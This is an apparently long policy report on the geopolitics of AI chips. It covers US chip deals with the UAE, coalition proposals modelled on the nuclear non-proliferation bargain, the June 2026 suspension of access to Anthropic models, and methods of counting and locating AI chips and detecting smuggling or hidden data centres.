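In its July rule, the Commerce Department values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The figure probably refers to the UAE's March 2025 pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years, since actual investment was far lower. The department also promised to look favourably on chip exports to the UAE that involve MGX, a state-backed Emirati AI investment fund.

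None of the published terms binds either side under international law. Export licences and regulations are American law, and the US government can change them without the Gulf states' consent. If the UAE dropped its political commitments, its companies would risk American penalties and the loss of future chips, and these risks are their main reasons to comply.

### Who checks

American companies do much of the checking. A cloud company that runs a data centre knows which accounts use its chips, and its engineers would notice if equipment disappeared. Under the reported plan, American companies would operate four fifths of the chips going to the UAE. Checks on G42's own chips would rely more on audits, usage records and inspections. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to track sensitive goods.

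The UAE can accept such scrutiny more easily than China could. The tradeoff Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security is less severe between partners, and the UAE already hosts American forces.

These checks are better at finding missing chips than hidden customers. Smuggling thousands of chips to China would leave empty racks, but renting them through a front company, the problem Mallaby raised, would not. The committee overseeing the Microsoft–G42 contract also has a conflict of interest, because its members come from the two companies that profit from the partnership. But Microsoft could face American penalties if it ignored a violation.

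The November 2026 rule on remote access also applies to data-centre operators in the Gulf. Morrison Foerster notes that this includes operators that were not party to the original sale of the chips. The July exemption does not release them from the rule, because it left in place restrictions based on how chips are used. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

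Congress may tighten the checks. In November 2026 Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged it to pass several chip-control bills, according to Hancock. The Chip Security Act, one of these bills, would require verifying the location of exported chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock he expects Nvidia to give more attention to checks on how its Gulf customers use the chips now that Jensen Huang has left.

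### Pax Silica

The State Department has extended this approach to a wider group through Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Fifteen countries signed it between December 2025 and June 2026. Qatar and Israel, which have no diplomatic relations, joined within 48 hours of each other in January. Members' contributions include Gulf money and energy, Dutch lithography machines and Israeli chip design.

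Pax Silica is a political declaration, and signing it does not entitle a country to a fixed number of chips. The United States still decides on exports through its own licences and rules, so it holds most of the power to reward or punish members. The declaration is meant to promote reliable supplies and trusted partnerships, and it sets no limit on how capable members' AI may become.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, makes the case for it in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). He argues that a country that builds its digital infrastructure on American chips, cloud platforms and models will face high switching costs for decades. He adds that the coalition could lose credibility if its main projects are never built, and that partners will turn against Washington if it treats them as vassals.

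### Alignment without limits

The deals have secured some alignment with the United States. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments, and the UAE chose American partners for its largest AI project. Security is harder to judge because neither government has published any audit results. Chavez warned in 2025 that, without effective oversight, the projects could use American technology without serving American interests. At that point Stargate UAE lacked a security contract like Microsoft's. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the July rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

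Defenders of the sales also argue that China will supply the Gulf if the United States refuses. CNAS makes a version of this argument, saying that American exports crowd out Chinese technology and give Washington influence over how countries use AI. The argument is weaker today than it may become, since Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips even for China. But data centres last many years, and Washington may prefer to win these customers before Huawei can compete for them.

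The deals expand the Gulf states' AI capabilities. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200 at training. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of a deal with China, 35,000 GB300s could complete the 10^27 FLOP training run forbidden by that deal in about 11 months. G42's reported annual share of 100,000 chips could complete it in under four months.

CNAS would prefer the United States to keep the most advanced AI training at home and in its closest allies, and to sell partners enough computing power for less demanding work. The tier rule would have helped do this by limiting chip quantities. The published terms of the Gulf deals set no comparable limit, and they let the UAE's armed forces buy chips without a licence. Washington's priority was to keep the chips away from China, and it had little reason to use its leverage to limit a friendly state's AI. If that changed, American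 cloud operators could probably watch for very large training runs as well as for Chinese customers, at least on the chips they operate.

### Does the leverage last?

The United States cannot easily recover chips that G42 or Humain owns, but it can refuse to sell more. That threat is stronger when chips improve quickly. Suppose a country has received 100,000 chips a year for four years. If chips have not improved, the next shipment would increase its computing power by 25%. If each year's chips are 1.5 times as fast as the previous year's, the next shipment would increase it by 62%. Installed chips also wear out, and their owners need software updates and spare parts.

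American companies can cut off access to the chips they operate, but the chips are on Emirati soil. In a serious dispute the UAE could seize the buildings, though it might struggle to run them without the American companies' staff and software. The security measures CNAS emphasizes therefore matter, particularly where the data centres hold the weights of advanced models.

The switching costs Fedasiuk describes make the UAE less likely to turn to China, but they do not ensure that Washington will punish a smaller violation. American companies with large data centres in the Gulf would lose money if the US government cut off chip supplies, and they would lobby against a cutoff, as Nvidia lobbied against restrictions on sales to China. The United States also relies on the UAE's bases and its help against Iran. The conditions for leverage drawn from Norris's work suggest that Washington would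 be less able to enforce its terms during a war, when it would need the UAE most.

The July rule gives the Commerce Department a regular chance to use its leverage. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts. If the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep it, and the department will consider their compliance record. The exemption for the UAE's government agencies has no expiry date.

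## Proposals for a coalition that shares chips with members

The United States bargained with the Gulf states one at a time and asked them mainly to keep its chips away from China. Some researchers have instead proposed a standing coalition, in which any state could obtain advanced chips by meeting published conditions. These would include AI safety rules, which are absent from the published terms of the Gulf deals. The proposal follows the nuclear bargain of the 1950s and 1960s, in which states received nuclear technology for peaceful use in return for accepting limits that inspectors could check.

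### The nuclear bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower set out the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The IAEA followed in 1957, and the UN General Assembly approved the NPT in June 1968. The treaty lets five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them.

The first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons very little. Stafford and Trager (2022) recount in *The IAEA Solution* that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of the weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures and added a right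 to civilian technology. Article IV of the final text commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Article III forbids them to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. About 40 countries can build a nuclear weapon, but only nine have one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many of the others rely on an American promise to defend them.

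The NPT has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea left. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi concedes that the regime failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb, but he calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

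*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether sharing civilian technology did more harm than good. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. One of these studies also finds that countries joining the NPT are less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither finding proves causation, since a country with no interest in the bomb has less reason to stay out of the treaty. Together they suggest that suppliers should help only countries that accept the treaty's limits. Most major suppliers adopted that policy only after India's test.

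### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), a legal researcher who once worked at OpenAI, adapts the nuclear bargain to AI in *Chips for Peace*. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the coalition, and most states willing to accept its terms could join. Members would make three commitments.

Members would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) at home. Developers would test these models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and governments would monitor large cloud providers to learn who was training them. The coalition's rules would not cover models without dangerous capabilities.

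Members that gain most from AI would also share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Each recipient could choose what it needed, such as subsidised access to models, computing power to run them, training for its engineers, or cash. These benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulation.

Finally, members would try to keep high-risk AI from non-members. They would coordinate export controls on chips and could extend these controls to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. Without this commitment, a company could escape the safety rules by moving to a country that had none.

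O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. The organisation he proposes would write standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would check compliance, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their own intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would end its access to frontier chips and software.

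He admits that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government building its own military model would have to police itself, and it would be least willing to accept reviewers from other countries on such a project. Expulsion is also a weak threat against the United States. Other members could withhold Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese manufacturing, but several of them depend on American military protection.

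### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a stricter link between regulation and access to chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states the agency had found compliant could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.

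To qualify, a state would have to regulate training runs above a compute threshold, which Belfield would initially set at 10^26 FLOP. Developers would notify their government before a large run, assess its risks, protect the weights from theft and let independent experts test the model before release. The state would also track its advanced chips. The agency would monitor national laws, companies and data centres, at first remotely and later perhaps through inspections.

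| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Almost every state | The United States and its democratic allies, then most states that accept the terms | The main chip-producing states, then others with certified regulation |
| What members do | Those without nuclear weapons forgo them and accept inspection | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, restrict exports to outsiders | Regulate large training runs, track chips, restrict exports to outsiders |
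| Who certifies | The IAEA | The organisation's experts and other members | The International AI Agency |
| What happens to outsiders | They can import nuclear material only under inspection | They lose access to frontier chips and software | They cannot buy the best chips in quantity until they comply |

The agreement would need few founders because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips. Belfield notes that many of those steps have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. The founding governments would have their own reason to enforce the rule, because a "compute haven" with lax laws could expose them to unsafe models and undercut their companies.

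It is less clear that the United States, which designs most of the chips, would qualify under Belfield's standard. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 created a framework for vetting advanced models before release, but developers can decline to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). An agency that applied the standard evenly might have to reject the United States. The coalition would then have to wait for stricter American law or make an exception, which other states would resent.

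Belfield expects that resentment in any case, because critics of the NPT have long attacked it for allowing some states but not others to have a dangerous technology. He answers that American export controls already restrict chips around the world, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to get them. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn that a powerful state could block trade that would otherwise have taken place, then ask for concessions in return for allowing it. A country that could buy Nvidia's chips freely before the controls might see membership this way.

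The coalition could answer its critics better if its rules also bound the suppliers and if recipients helped write them. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to take the lead in deciding which benefits the coalition offers. The history of the NPT supports him, since states without nuclear weapons won Article IV by refusing the superpowers' draft. The same history suggests that suppliers may not keep their commitments, since the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament and still have their weapons.

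Exclusion also encourages states to build their own chips or buy them elsewhere. Suppose full access to the coalition's chips is worth 100 to a country, and the Chinese chips it could buy instead are worth 20. The country will accept rules with a burden of up to 80. If Chinese chips improve until they are worth 70, that limit falls to 30. The states that the coalition turned away would be natural customers for Huawei, and their orders would help pay for the improvement.

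In 2024 Belfield judged China to be years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips in quantity. McGuire's low estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 suggests that the coalition would still have a strong bargaining position today. It could lose that position in the time it takes to set up an inspection system. The IAEA, for example, did not agree its standard terms for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened.

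Admitting China would solve part of this problem. O'Keefe thinks an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China were a member. Belfield considers an agency without China more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls, and Western fears of espionage. A coalition without China might raise safety standards among American allies, but it would place no safety obligations on China, the United States' main competitor.

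### Chips, cloud access, models or money?

Chips are one of several benefits a coalition could offer. Dennis and colleagues divide the options into the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and a share of the profits. They do not score these options, so the ratings below are rough judgements based partly on their analysis. "Ease of checking" means how easily the supplier can see what the recipient does with the benefit.

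| | Value to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | Added risk | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, if it has power and engineers | Low once delivered | High | Low to medium |
| Cloud access | Medium to high | High | Medium | High |
| Access to models on the developer's servers | Medium | High | Low to medium | High |
| Model weights to download | Medium to high | None | High | Low |
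| Money | High | Low once paid | Low | Low |

Sharing chips carries the most risk because it gives the recipient the most freedom to develop its own AI. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the coalition and keep the chips and weights it received. Dennis and colleagues add that having more developers at the frontier could increase pressure to skip safety tests. Hardware that enforces rules on a chip's use might reduce these risks, but it needs more research. Belfield expects a state that leaves to fall behind as its chips become outdated, but that would not stop a state that needs them for only one forbidden training run.

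Cloud access has the same advantages for the supplier as the rented chips discussed earlier, since the provider can watch for large training runs and stop them. The recipient can still train models, so it gets much of the benefit of having the chips.

Model access suits countries that are more interested in using AI than building it. In early 2025, having a leading model process about a million words of input and produce about a million words of output cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A subsidy could be worth a lot to users there. It would not help the roughly one third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access, and falling prices may make it worth less each year.

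Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government with no use for a data centre can spend it on clinics instead. It adds little risk unless the recipient uses it to buy chips elsewhere. However, rich countries have a poor record of paying. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

Cloud access looks like the best compromise for a supplier, but recipients may share the Chinese government's fear of relying on technology that a foreign government can switch off. An event in June 2026 gave every government reason to take that fear seriously.

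### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to turn off both models for every customer to comply. It had released Fable 5 to the public only that week.

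American allies received no special treatment. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO lost access without notice, and the White House told the British government there was "zero chance" of the exemption it had asked for (The Next Web, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

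The interruption probably did little lasting damage, because it affected only two new models for less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But Nolan (2026) points out in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had never before used its power to cut off foreign access to American AI, a power some Europeans had called a "kill switch". A threat to withdraw model access from a state that breaks an agreement is now easy to believe.

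The matching promise, that a state which keeps the agreement will keep its access, is harder to believe. The government's letter did not detail its security concern, which Anthropic understood to be about a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic, which Trump had criticised, than with foreign users. On either explanation, the allies lost access for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

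Doubt about future access weakens an inducement, as the compliance formula from the first section shows. With a gain from cheating of 30, a benefit of 20 and a further penalty of 5, deterrence required a 55% chance of catching the cheater in time. Suppose the state thinks it has a 50% chance of losing its access whatever it does. Cheating then puts an expected benefit of only 10 at risk, so inspectors need a 67% chance (30/45) of catching it in time, even though the supplier is offering the same access.

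The state will also look for alternatives. After the order, politicians in France and the Netherlands called for European independence in AI (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, a French AI company. If Europe builds good models of its own, access to American models will be a weaker inducement, even if Washington never cuts it off again.

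The order therefore made the safer inducements less attractive. On 12 June, it would not have affected a government that already had its own chips and a downloaded copy of a model's weights. Governments now have more reason to ask for chips and weights than for cloud or model access, although these are the hardest benefits for a coalition to monitor or recover.

A coalition could make its promises more credible by not letting any one government decide alone to suspend a member's access. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, which might include a vote before any suspension. The vote would restrain the US government only if American law gave it force. The IAEA addresses a similar fear about nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that comply with safeguards but lose their supply. A coalition could likewise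 keep computing power in reserve in several countries, though it would need a great deal to replace an American cloud provider.

### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

The leading state could also share its research findings. Stafford and Trager argue that this could persuade a rival to stay out of a dangerous race, even where an offer of money would fail.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, either can fund research that may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Any advance beyond the leader's current knowledge might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Until then, a state gets the full value of a discovery that only it has, but the two states split the value if both have it.

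Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to the race permanently. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

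In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 a period, so each one the leader shares moves 0.45 a period from the leader to the laggard. The laggard's restraint saves 1.5 a period: 1 in research costs, plus 0.25 in expected accident losses for each state. Even so, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather race than share.

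Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", and it does not always apply. If discoveries short of the breakthrough are worth little, a distant laggard may drop out without any deal. Less intuitively, higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per period, the leader has so little to fear that it will not share, whatever the gap between it and the laggard.

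Payments can fail where sharing works because payments let the gap between the leader and the laggard grow. Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stop its research and shares nothing. After enough discoveries, the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still punish a leader that breaks the agreement. This partly addresses the problem that the June order exposed, because the laggard does not have to trust the leader's good intentions. It applies only to countries that could plausibly race, which excludes most potential members of a chip coalition.

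The results depend on the strong assumptions that negotiators can count discoveries, that the laggard can use shared knowledge without causing accidents, and that neither state can attack or sabotage the other. They also assume that the leader can keep its discoveries secret until it chooses to share them, which is doubtful for AI. If a laggard can learn the leader's methods anyway, as the follower does in Gan's model of a pause, it has less reason to give up its own research in exchange for them.

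Sharing too much would also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A bargain that narrowed the gap could remove that restraint. Keeping the gap constant would be hard because there is no agreed unit for measuring AI knowledge, and one good idea may be worth more than a hundred minor ones.

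The bargain also lets the leader continue towards transformative AI. The arrangement may reduce the danger if most of it comes from haste and from two states making separate mistakes, but it offers little to a government that fears transformative AI no matter who builds it. If the United States led and China followed, China would also have to accept permanent second place, which it is unlikely to do in return for older American discoveries.

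Verification could be imperfect, however. Stafford and Trager examine a version in which the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research in secret. Under some conditions the laggard still complies, because research is expensive and an accident would expose the secret work. In another version the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse if the leader happens to have nothing new to share on time. Stafford and Trager do not test a case in which neither side can monitor the other.

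They also expect that a state could not cheat on a large scale without hiring people and acquiring resources that others would notice. In AI, the most noticeable of those resources would be chips, so the argument depends on how well other governments can find them.

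## Finding and counting AI chips

Before states can limit each other's computing power, they need to know how many AI chips each of them has and where. Inspectors would have to check the chips that a state declares and look for any that it hides. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers both tasks, assuming that the cheat is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Five need none from the suspected state, three work only if it admits inspectors, and two depend on common rules for chip design.

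### From the factory to the registry

In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, each state starts by declaring where its AI data centres are, how many chips each one holds and who owns them. These declarations go into a registry, which owners update whenever a chip moves or changes owner. The first count would be the hardest part, because millions of AI chips are already in use and no central body has tracked them. States could make counting easier by moving chips into fewer buildings. A university could still own its chips after moving them to a shared data centre, and governments could offer tax breaks to owners who agree to move theirs.

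The other parties can then compare the declaration with chipmakers' records. The number of chips a state has made or imported, minus those it has exported or scrapped, should equal the number it declares. New chips are the easiest to track, since advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors there could record each chip's serial number and trace the chip to a data centre.

If inspectors cannot count finished chips, they have to estimate output. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. Even if inspectors know exactly how many wafers a factory processes, they may not know what share of the chips work. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips, would produce 240,000 working chips a month if 40% of them work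 and 420,000 if 70% do.

Inspectors also need to see chips destroyed. If a state with a million chips reports that 5% of them failed last year, and nobody checks, it could move 50,000 working chips to a secret site.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors do not have to examine every declared chip. They can draw serial numbers at random from the registry and check that each chip is where it should be. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one gap is

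1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 1% missing and 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The result depends on the share of chips that is missing and very little on the total number of chips, so a theft of a fixed size is harder to notice in a larger stock. The table shows this for 5,000 missing chips, which Scher and Thiergart use as an example of a small cluster that could still matter.

| Chips declared | Share missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
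|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 500,000 | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 10 million | 0.05% | 14% | About 6,000 |

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, regardless of which data centre they are in. Suppose a state declares a million chips, spread evenly over 100 data centres, and has emptied one of the centres. Inspectors who checked 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of discovering that some were missing, but they would have to visit about 95 of the 100 centres. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors who visited 18 centres would have only an 18% chance of choosing the empty one, even if they checked every chip they found.

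Once inspectors have counted the chips, seals and cameras could show whether any are moved between visits, without revealing the data on them. IAEA inspectors put numbered seals on containers of nuclear material, and on their next visit they can see whether anyone has opened them. Inspectors could seal racks of chips in the same way. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding cameras and controls at the perimeter, so that nobody could carry chips out unseen.

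None of these checks covers chips that never entered the registry. Suppose a state has a million chips, declares 900,000 and hides the rest. Every declared chip is in its place, so inspectors will find none missing whether they check 300 or all 900,000. They would get the same result if the state had hidden nothing, so they can't use it to detect hidden chips.

Production records could reveal the missing 100,000 chips only if their error is smaller than that. For Chinese chips, the error is currently much larger. The two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output given earlier differ by about 600,000.

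### Locating a chip by timed signals

Location verification could replace many of the visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and returns the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply two milliseconds after sending it a signal, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

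The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the chip's key could install it in another machine near the server, and that machine would then answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 chip has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that it would be safe from the most capable governments. They expected more secure chips to take at least two years to develop. A quicker option would be to enclose each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor. They thought these cases might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

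The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that wants the United States to require such checks, says timed signals between a chip and a server can locate the chip to within about 50 miles, with only a software update. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not to reveal that someone had moved a chip from a declared building to a hidden one across town. The server has to be fairly close to the chip, so a foreign government checking chips deep inside China would need servers there that it trusted.

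A chip disconnected from the network cannot respond to queries. A missing response would give inspectors a reason to visit, but it would not prove smuggling, since banks and armies often keep sensitive computers offline.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the largest known use of location verification for AI chips. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health of a customer's chips. The software also measures delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate the chips' location about as accurately as other internet services can, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

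On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date and did not say whether the rule covers equipment already installed. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to a report on a Chinese news site (凤凰网, 2026, *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具*).

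The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the total. Even if Nvidia earned $50,000 per chip, its latest quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion would represent about 2 million chips, and the number covered would equal roughly 5% of one quarter's sales. There seem to be no published independent trials of the tool's accuracy or resistance to tampering.

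### What smuggling shows

American export controls have already tested how well a government can track chips after they are sold. In 2025, according to PC Gamer, the Justice Department shut down a $160 million smuggling operation, and the *Financial Times* reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had reached China. In March 2026, the department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to a June report by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

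At $30,000 a chip, the $160 million operation would have involved about 5,000 chips and the $1 billion about 33,000. The smallest of the three sums would buy a cluster of the size used in the sampling table. These figures cover only the cases investigators found, so they don't measure how many chips got through unnoticed.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said that the company's chips were not being diverted to China. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts those assurances with his answers to House investigators on 1 December, when he often said he did not know or could not recall. He did acknowledge that some chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

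Huang told a Senate committee two days later that he believed smuggling was taking place further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies, and it may not know who the final users are. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia had learned of some affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought its chips, only from recent press coverage. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia. If Nvidia does not know where its chips go after the first sale, its records alone cannot supply an inventory, and a registry would have to follow each chip through every resale.

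### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, announced plans for a law on chip location, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported. The resulting Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them illegally. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement.

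The mechanism could take several forms, including inspections, statements by companies or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These forms would provide very different levels of assurance. A smuggler's front company could sign a false statement, but it would need the chip's key to fake a timed signal.

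The bill describes the inspections only as "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that owners could move chips before an expected visit. The objection is sound, because the sampling formula fails if the owner can fill gaps with chips borrowed from another site. Inspectors therefore need to arrive at short notice or check many sites at once.

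In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests Foster is right that the requirements are basically feasible. The association still has a point that the system is untested, at least against a government trying to defeat it.

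On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The bill that lawmakers then introduced includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), but has not yet become law.

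Even if Congress passes it, the act would apply only to exports. It would not count chips inside the United States, and China would insist on counting those in any mutual agreement. It would also do little about rented chips, which stay in approved locations while Chinese developers use them remotely. Scott cited reports of such remote use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in his opening statement, which appears in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

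### Looking for undeclared sites

States can search for hidden data centres without the suspected state's permission. The table summarises Wasil and colleagues' five methods for doing so.

| Method | What it could reveal | Precedent | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment and waste heat | The IAEA uses satellite images to plan inspections | Underground sites and concealed cooling |
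| Power monitoring | Unexplained heavy use of electricity | Economists have used energy data to question China's growth figures | Other industries that use as much power |
| Customs records | Imports beyond what declared sites need | American checks on the buyers of exported arms | Older or home-made chips |
| Financial records | Large payments for chips | Bank reports of suspicious payments | Shell companies |
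| Whistleblowers | Sites that only insiders know about | An American regulator pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties | Secrecy and fear of punishment |

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because this heat is difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have capacities above 10 megawatts, and in 2024 less than a fifth of the power used by data centres went to AI. A small AI cluster could therefore pass for an ordinary data centre.

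The disagreement is mostly about how large a site must be for a search to find it. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, which would draw about 60 megawatts at 1.2 kilowatts per chip. But the amount of computing chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, in three years a cluster that needs 1.5 megawatts could do the same computing as one that needs 6 megawatts today.

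False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a country has 500 buildings that use enough power for a small cluster, and 5 of them secretly contain one. A search method that flags 90% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 29 buildings, of which 4 or 5 would contain clusters. Someone would have to enter the buildings to tell which ones. The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea were a false alarm of this kind.

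Neither report tests its methods on a hidden AI data centre, so their estimates are based on engineering and on experience with other weapons. The Open Nuclear Network, a research group, used commercial satellite images to find signs of new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. This shows that outsiders can find such signs in public data, but the group already knew which site to examine.

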